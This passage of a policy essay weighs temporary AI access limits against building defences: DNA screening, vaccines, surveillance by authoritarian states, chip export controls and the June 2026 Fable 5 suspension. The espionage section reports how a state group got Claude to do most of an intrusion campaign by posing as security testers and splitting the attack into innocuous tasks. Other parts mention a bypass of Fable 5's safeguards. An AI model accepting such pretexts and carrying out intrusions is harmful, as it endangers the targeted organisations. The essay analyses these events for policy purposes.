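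The gap in coverage is the serious one, because a terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen everybody. They could, since a company that has built a screening system for its university customers can run other orders through it cheaply, but a provider with no federally funded customers would have no reason to screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap and notes that legislative text already exists. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California has considered a similar rule.

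Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American screening rules without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules. Suppliers that serve only countries without rules would still not be covered, and a careful attacker would look for them.

### Vaccines and antivirals

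A vaccine made after an outbreak begins can't prevent the first wave. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December, which was a record. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Factories would still have to make billions of doses after that.

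The alternative is a broad vaccine, which protects against a whole family of viruses and could be given in advance. In May 2025 the American health department announced a $500 million programme to develop such vaccines, and aimed to have a universal influenza vaccine approved in 2029. Three months later it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly as much, although the fastest Covid vaccines had used mRNA. In November 2026 Gronvall was still arguing for more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

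Broad antivirals would help people who are already ill, and doctors could use them before a matching vaccine existed. But they also take a long time to develop. Pfizer's Covid pill reached patients almost two years after the virus's genome was published, even though the company had a head start from earlier work on a related virus. Amodei's estimate that a defence would take years even in the best case therefore seems right for medicines, but it is too pessimistic for some other defences.

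### Respirators and early warning

Protective equipment works against any airborne pathogen, even an unidentified one, and a respirator doesn't need a clinical trial for each new virus. The equipment is one of the measures on Toner's list that are unrelated to AI. The American government already runs a stockpile, so it needs money to buy more but doesn't need a new law.

In early 2020, 3M doubled its output of disposable respirators in about two months, to nearly 100 million a month worldwide, and expected to need another year to double it again. Twenty million health workers using one each a day would need 600 million a month. Far fewer reusable respirators would be needed, because 20 million could protect the same workers for months. A government that ordered them in late 2026 could plausibly have enough for hospitals and power stations during 2027. Protecting the whole population would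 take longer.

Early detection gives other defences more time to work. If cases doubled every four days (an invented figure), finding an outbreak two weeks earlier would mean finding it with about one eleventh as many people infected, since 2^(14/4) is roughly 11. Many places test sewage for this purpose. The American public health agency, the CDC, launched its national network in September 2020 and had more than 400 sites by February 2022. Such networks mainly test for pathogens chosen in advance. Spotting an engineered one may require sequencing everything in a sample, which costs more. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the network's yearly budget from about $125 million to $25 million, which would be hard to justify if the developers' ratings are even roughly correct.

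The table compares these defences with open equivalents arriving between January and November 2027. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Defence | Position in late 2026 | Time still needed | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers | Binding policy, phasing in | Until about October 2027 | Only if open equivalents come late |
| DNA screening for all other American buyers | Voluntary; Senate bill introduced | Unknown, since it needs Congress | Doubtful |
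| Respirators for essential workers | Federal stockpile; willing manufacturers | Months to about a year | Yes, if orders come soon |
| Sewage testing for known pathogens | National network; proposed cuts | About 17 months for the first 400 sites | In part |
| Universal influenza vaccine | Federal programme | Until 2029, if all goes well | No |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen | Cannot start until someone identifies it | 11 months on past record; 100 days as a goal | No |

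### Whether biology justifies longer limits

At first glance, the case for a long restriction is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Biological defences take years to build, a software update can't undo a pandemic, and far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than with code.

A long delay may not be possible, even if it is needed. If open equivalents arrive between January and November 2027 and the universal influenza vaccine arrives at the start of 2029, the shortfall is 14 to 24 months. Six extra months of restriction would still leave a gap of eight to 18 months, and influenza is only one family of viruses. For the DNA screening policy, the shortfall is nine months at worst, and six extra months would remove most of it. The strongest argument for a limit in biology is therefore that it gives the quick defences time, even though the slow ones are why people want it. Keeping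 restrictions in place until broad vaccines exist would amount to lasting nonproliferation, with the difficulties that Toner describes.

A restriction can also slow the defence it is meant to protect. Anthropic limits the use of Opus 5.5 and its Fable models for biology research that could serve good or harmful ends, which is bound to include some work on vaccines. Approved users can get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards designed to support the life sciences. Whether this keeps delays short depends on how quickly a laboratory in, say, Lagos can get approval.

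Those who favour resilience first have a good reply to the idea of a longer limit, which is to guard the materials that a model can't supply. A DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got advice from a closed model, a stolen one, a downloaded one or a textbook, so this check still works after the weights are public. It also affects fewer people, because few of the hundreds of millions who use chatbots will ever buy synthetic DNA. Those who do have to prove who they are and perhaps wait a few days, but nobody has to read their conversations or decide which research they may publish.

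This reply is right about liberty and durability, but less convincing in its claim that checkpoints can do everything that access limits do. Checkpoints have known gaps, and AI is widening one of them by helping people design sequences that older screening would miss. They also would not have stopped most of the researchers whom Anthropic banned, since suppliers tend to approve scientists at established institutes. Access limits did little to stop the best-organised of those researchers either, so neither approach offers much against state programmes.

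To guard against novices and small groups, a sensible policy would limit models for the months it will take to get screening ready. The limit would apply only to detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and it could end when screening covers every American buyer and can recognise threats by what they do. Congress and NIST could make that happen in a year or so if they wanted to, and the public could see whether they had.

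## Misuse by authoritarian governments

The adaptation window is shorter when the misuser is a state, because a state may be able to train or steal a model before anyone publishes one. The people it threatens may also be unable to use the window to defend themselves. For example, a government that wants to read its citizens' messages can ban the encryption that would stop it. In that case, D, the time it takes to put defences in place, may never end.

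Repression at home, attacks abroad and the sale of repressive tools need different levels of AI capability, so a limit that hampers one may not affect another. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Use | What it needs | Widely available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces in a crowd | Specialised vision models of the 2010s | Yes, for years |
| Sorting posts and messages by political content | A small language model | Yes |
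| Investigating one person across many records | A capable AI agent, and the records | Probably, for simple cases |
| Breaking into ordinary networks | Roughly the best models of late 2025, and skilled operators | Yes, since about mid-2026 |
| Breaking into well-defended networks with little human help | The best closed models of late 2026 | No |
| Selling surveillance systems abroad | The same AI as at home, plus equipment and support | Yes, from several suppliers |

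### Surveillance and censorship at home

Authoritarian governments can carry out much of their repression with little AI. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang. The system behind the app flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. It depended on a huge collection of records and on officers who followed up the alerts, so limits on the best models of 2026 would not affect it.

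There is evidence that facial recognition, by now an old technology, helps governments keep control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined almost three million Chinese government contracts with records of protests and found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. It also found that weather favorable to protest led to less of it where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. The contracts date from before ChatGPT, so language models did not contribute to the effect.

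Language models help censors mainly by doing work that would otherwise need human readers. Keyword filters miss satire and allusion, and a human censor can read only so many posts. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (Rollet, 2025) describes a dataset from an unsecured server with 133,000 examples of text for a language model to sort, including complaints about corrupt police and an old saying about how power fades. Nobody has established who built the system, but its stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to censorship and propaganda. *The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) found AI in use in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and work on models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. It draws on official and company documents, which are better evidence of what agencies want than of how well their systems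 work.

Developers' threat reports provide narrower but more direct evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries, supposedly for Chinese security services, though OpenAI could not verify that description. The tool itself seemed to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the ban deprived its makers of a programming assistant but did not disable it. In October 2025, OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked for help planning a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs. The request is evidence of intent but does not show that the system was built.

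A third case, from OpenAI's February 2026 report, involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal may have done little to hinder the operation. The status reports also described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts used against critics abroad.

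It is too late for nonproliferation measures to keep authoritarian governments from using AI to recognise faces and read posts. Better models could still help them investigate more people individually. The number of officers limits how many people a secret police force can investigate, and an agent that reads through someone's messages, purchases and journeys would remove much of that limit. There may still be time to delay access to agents that do this reliably, but Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, and the Chinese government needs no one's permission to use their models.

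### Espionage and sabotage abroad

The best-documented espionage case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude scouted networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decisions per campaign. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

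Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and "secrets" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other defenders to look for, and China denied involvement. The account is detailed, but it comes from one company with a commercial interest in appearing powerful and vigilant.

If a model does 80 to 90 percent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, assuming staff time is the only limit. This extra capacity matters more to a state than any single break-in, because well-funded intelligence services could already get into most of the targets they cared about, but not all of them at once. Russian hackers, for example, cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 without help from a language model.

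The Chinese state hackers known as GTG-1002 needed a leading closed model of September 2025 and mostly ordinary attack tools for their campaign. In June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which got about as far in AISI's simulated networks as Opus 4.5, a model released after the campaign. Attackers without access to the closed model that GTG-1002 used therefore had to wait at most nine months for a comparable open one.

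Other state hackers have used both closed and open-weight models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases. Ukrainian officials and Google described malware from the Russian group APT28 that used an open-weight Alibaba model, hosted on Hugging Face, to write its commands. The Russian case is less technically impressive because the commands were simple, but it shows that a state will use a rival developer's free model when that model is good enough.

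Anthropic could monitor GTG-1002, ban its accounts and warn the victims because the group used its hosted model. Developers can't see what a state does with its own copy of a model, so they can't include those operations in their reports. If they report fewer state operations in 2027, the reason may only be that the hackers have switched to models they run themselves.

Limits on closed models can still help against misuse by authoritarian governments. Defenders with trusted access can fix security flaws that spies, as well as thieves, would otherwise exploit. The limits also delay governments that have no leading AI developers of their own and must download, steal or buy models.

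### Selling the tools to other governments

Governments that can't build a surveillance system can usually buy one. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found that at least 75 of the 176 countries it examined used AI for surveillance. Huawei supplied at least 50 countries, and American companies supplied 32. This count includes lawful policing as well as abuse, so it doesn't show how many governments use the tools for repression.

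In September 2025, more than 100,000 leaked documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks described its sale to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar of systems modelled on China's national internet filter. The systems inspect traffic, find people who use tools to evade censorship and block those tools. None of this needs a frontier model. The customers are paying for equipment, installation and technical support.

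Controls on models therefore do little about this trade, and the existing controls on suppliers are also incomplete. In 2019 the United States blacklisted Hikvision, SenseTime and several other surveillance companies over Xinjiang, which limits what they can buy from America but does not restrict whom they can sell to.

### Chip export controls as a frontier target

Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips working together. A country with fewer of them has to train smaller models, train for longer or run fewer experiments, so it reaches each level of ability later. Export controls rely on this delay, and are a frontier target in Toner's sense because they aim at whoever is near the front rather than at any particular misuse.

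The American government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, has changed the rules repeatedly since, and relaxed them in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse nearly every application, to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The rule's stated aim is technological superiority. It excludes military users, but none of its conditions concerns whether the buyer's customers include the police.

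In November the government also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries that they could not buy for use at home. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is equal to about 750 H200s (Investing News Network, *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia*, 2026). If a data centre refuses to describe its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew that it would exceed the limit (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

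| Destination | American position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips up to the H200's class | Case-by-case licences |
| Buyers in China, more advanced chips such as Blackwell | Presumption of denial |
| Data centres abroad serving Chinese companies above the limit | Licence required; existing operators have 90 days |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned recipients |

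The same November rule that tightened controls on the chips used to train AI models also formally removed the export control category for the weights of finished models. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that category.

Neither rule restricts models that are already public, and they barely affect surveillance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry wants to sort ten billion messages a day, each 50 tokens long, with a small model that reads 10,000 tokens a second on one H200. It would need about 580 chips, far fewer than it takes to train the next leading model. The November rule lets a foreign data centre rent out more than 580 chips without this licence, and China's own chips could do the job too.

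The chips that the US withholds from China also change over time. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump suggested in November that he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them. That is consistent with trying to stay ahead of China, but it would make no sense if the aim were to keep a fixed capability from the Chinese police.

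### Whether the controls buy time or speed up substitutes

IFP's case for a longer lead appeared earlier: more computing power for the United States relative to China means more months in which to prepare. The November rule allows a rough check on how many. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites IFP's estimate that rented chips abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If the rule removed all of it, China would have three quarters of what it had. In the simple formula from earlier, with training efficiency improving tenfold a year, that is worth

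log(4/3) / log 10 ≈ 0.125 years

or about six weeks. If the rented share had grown to a third, as IFP expects by the end of 2027, the gain would be about two months. The real effect could be larger if Chinese companies rent their best chips for training and use domestic ones for everything else. A former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they could not legally import. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but if it is true, the past controls bought less time than they appeared to, and enforcement could buy more.

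Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long said that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States, though it would also benefit his company. Events in 2026 support part of the argument. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

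One reason was that Beijing was now the one restricting imports of the chips. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number under its own licences, and by then domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) also reported the halt. At an assumed $30,000 each, the quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

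China's leaders want independence in chips, and past controls probably strengthened that wish. But they kept pursuing it after the United States offered to sell them chips, so relaxing the controls did not restore their dependence. In November Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his government's policy.

Both arguments can be right about different years. Suppose that, without controls, China buys 100 units of American computing power a year and makes 20, and that its own output grows 30 percent a year. With controls it buys only 20, but its output grows 80 percent a year. (All of this is invented.)

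| Year | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40 |
| 1 | 126 | 56 |
| 2 | 134 | 85 |
| 3 | 144 | 137 |
| 4 | 157 | 230 |

In this example, the controls gain about three years and then backfire. That trade might be acceptable to someone who wants time to repair hospital networks, but it shouldn't be to someone who wants permanent American leadership. The outcome depends on how fast Chinese chip output can grow, which is why IFP also wants stricter controls on the machines that make chips. If those controls hold, Chinese factories can't expand as quickly, even if the government wants them to.

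The controls have other drawbacks. China threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia put orders on hold while it waited to learn how companies could get licences, which also hurts data centres that have no Chinese customers.

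### China's position on open models

In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. In the same speech, he also warned about AI's advance. Chinese policy since then has reflected both positions. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and by the autumn officials had drafted the licensing rules, described earlier, for the largest and best models.

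The Chinese government has good reasons to keep allowing open releases. Free models win users abroad, and *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. But the government also has reason to fear these releases, because a model that can attack an American power grid can also be used against China's, and the Communist Party does not want to arm its own opponents. Business Standard also reports that Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict their open models.

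If Beijing did start refusing licences, criminals and foreign governments would have to wait longer. The Chinese security services would not, because export licences don't restrict what a company supplies at home. Beijing could also approve a sale to a friendly government that it would refuse to the general public. A Chinese nonproliferation measure might therefore give defenders more time to prepare against terrorists without reducing Chinese repression or the export of its tools.

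### What the US-China talks have produced

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and chip controls stayed off the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later the two governments agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue. The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

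The US-China AI incident channel still lacks most of its details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then an agreement on when to tell each other. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

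The main result from Shenzhen concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Xinhua's vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), refers to keeping AI under human control. On paper, the agreement Bessent described goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which was about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But "major" is open to wide interpretation, and Bessent mentioned no way of checking compliance. The leaders' next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

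Some of this could help defenders. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests in China would give defenders earlier forecasts of what the next open model can do. IFP would go further and use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. But an alert channel is for accidents, and a government will not use it to report its own espionage. Neither side's description of the talks mentions surveillance of its own citizens. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

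### Resilience when the government is the threat

A journalist who fears the secret police can't ask her government for help the way a hospital that fears ransomware can. The defences that would protect her mostly need someone outside the government's reach to build or maintain them.

End-to-end encryption is the most useful of these because it makes messages unreadable to the company that carries them, so a censor can't classify them there even with a better language model. Many encrypted systems still keep a record of who talked to whom, and encryption doesn't protect messages once police have seized an unlocked phone or installed spyware on it. People outside the country can write the software, but they need a way to get it to users inside. In 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders.

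Tools for getting around censorship have the same problem, and they also need constant repair because suppliers like Geedge are paid to find and block them. The work falls to volunteers, foreign charities and democratic governments, and the governments can be unreliable. In March 2025 the American government tried to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for many such tools, and the fund had to sue to keep it. A few million dollars for the people who maintain these tools would probably help a dissident in Minsk more than another month of delay in releasing a frontier model.

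Limits on data collection have to be in place before a government turns repressive, because a government already bent on repression will not pass or obey them. A city that deletes its camera footage after a week leaves a future police state little of it to search with AI. Independent courts and newspapers also have to exist beforehand, because a government that controls the judges can ignore any limit on surveillance. In countries that are already repressive, foreign companies can help a little by collecting less data about their users and storing it elsewhere. Exiled journalists and foreign courts can expose abuses and sometimes punish a supplier, but they can't make police in Xinjiang delete their records.

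In countries that are still free, the adaptation window for these protections closes when a government turns against its own citizens, and the lag between closed and open models doesn't predict when that will be. Chip controls and trusted access can give a ministry more time to harden its network against foreign spies, but they can't give a parliament more time to pass a privacy law before then.

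## Whether temporary controls give governments lasting power

Controls on AI can also make a government more powerful at home, and whoever wins the next election inherits those controls. One cause of authoritarian creep is that a given AI capability gets cheaper over time, so a government that wants to keep limiting it has more people to watch every year.

Suppose ten organisations can afford to train a model with some dangerous capability, and each tenfold fall in price puts it within reach of ten times as many. If the price falls tenfold a year, roughly as IFP's estimate of training efficiency implies, a licensing office that starts with ten organisations to supervise will have 10,000 after three years. Inspectors can visit ten companies, but to keep track of 10,000, many of them unknown to it, the office would need chip sellers and cloud companies to report on their customers. Once somebody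 published the weights, it would also have to look for copies. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even remote access to capable closed ones.

An interim measure avoids most of this if it ends while few people have the capability. But officials may keep the powers they acquired for it, or use them for other purposes.

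### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is. It may be precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because officials expect harm rather than because harm has happened. It may burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customer might misuse its model. And it may bypass normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention doesn't have to meet all three criteria to be extraordinary, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. It also needs a stronger justification if a less restrictive alternative would work.

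Many rules that hardly anyone finds alarming are also precautionary and burden people who have done nothing wrong. A law on the sale of explosives, for example, restricts law-abiding shops before anyone gets hurt. It seems ordinary mainly because a legislature debated it, anyone can read it, and a shopkeeper can challenge it in court. Bypassing the normal process therefore seems to matter most for authoritarian creep, because that process lets people outside the executive narrow or end a control.

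The most useful precedent in the essay is the American government's attempt in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from foreign criminals and spies. The government restricted exports, proposed that products include a backdoor for its own use, and investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released a free encryption program that spread abroad. For much of the decade, companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. The government dropped most limits on commercial encryption in January 2000, more than eight years after Zimmermann released his program.

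This precedent only partly supports the worry about creep. The controls largely ended, prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, and officials never got their general backdoor. But people abroad could get strong encryption long before 2000, so the controls outlasted much of their purpose while leaving ordinary users with weaker products. Controls on AI could do the same, since a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. But a government has more reason to delay models that build exploits than it had to delay encryption, because an exploit can shut down a hospital, while encryption mostly hid criminals' messages from the police.

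Congress handled another fear of that period better. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The slow legislative process that Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect narrowed the rule before it took effect.

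### June 2026

In June 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary arrangement for dangerous models, and ten days later it effectively forced a company to switch two of them off.

President Trump signed the executive order for the voluntary arrangement on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in its section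 on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 is for the general public and has more safeguards. The next day, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

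On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, including foreign persons in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the reason. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both his account and the company's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had also tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

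In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood the bypass as asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, hardly any company could release a new one. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

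Anthropic had a strong interest in downplaying the problem, but a security researcher who reviewed the findings agreed that the testers had asked only what normal defenders would ask. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes her calling the government's response "an own goal."

On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained offline. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". The limit lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government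 Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*.

Commerce withdrew its order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Some accounts put the suspension at 19 days because Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce notify a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice takes effect immediately, without the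 public comment period that usually precedes a new rule.

The regulation was a poor fit because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter also covered civilians in countries such as Canada. The statute fits the letter's purpose better. But neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions an end date or a test for lifting the restriction, so the controls seem to have been interim mostly in name.

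Treating remote use of a model as an export was new. Customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export unless the user also receives the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The House would have had little need for the bill if Commerce already had that power.

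Commerce might argue that access to a model is as good as an export because a foreign developer can distill the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules don't treat ordinary software this way, and it is hard to see why they should treat AI models differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code counts as an export, but giving that person the finished program does not, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from the program to its source code.

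Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority at least plausible. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That argument supports limiting dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

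A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. But *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims soon after the government withdrew the order.

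The case ended without a ruling on the government's theory, so Commerce can try it again. An order that lasts 18 days may therefore leave the government with more power than one that lasts long enough for a court to strike it down. Commerce removed its export category for model weights in November, but its claim to control access by private letter is harder to repeal because that claim was never in a published rule.

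### Judging the June measures

The table applies Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria to the three June measures. They published their essay in May, before these measures, so the judgements in the table are not theirs.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses the normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access, 2 June | Yes | A little; developers can decline | Partly; an executive order, but voluntary |
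| Licence requirement, 12 June | Yes | Yes; Anthropic and all users of both models | Largely; a private letter based on a disputed reading of the law |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Yes | Somewhat; OpenAI and customers who had to wait | Largely; a request with no published criteria |

Kapoor and Narayanan had already placed a rumoured order on voluntary testing low on their scale, and thought it could help defenders if officials did it well. The licence requirement would rank much higher, partly because a less restrictive alternative existed. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, compares the requirement with the usual practice for software flaws, in which the government tells the company about the problem in confidence, gives it a deadline to fix it, and takes stronger action only if that fails. She points out that the settlement itself restored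 Mythos 5 to a limited group, so a narrower measure was possible.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a milder reading, that officials had a real safety concern but used the wrong legal tool because export law was the only one immediately available. That seems plausible, but creep is still a concern because a government that finds a power useful in one emergency will probably consider using it in the next.

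The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, although an interim measure is supposed to give them time to work. Repairs continued because Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including the Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing's partners were using. But CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders, and nobody seems to have identified any repair that it made possible. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

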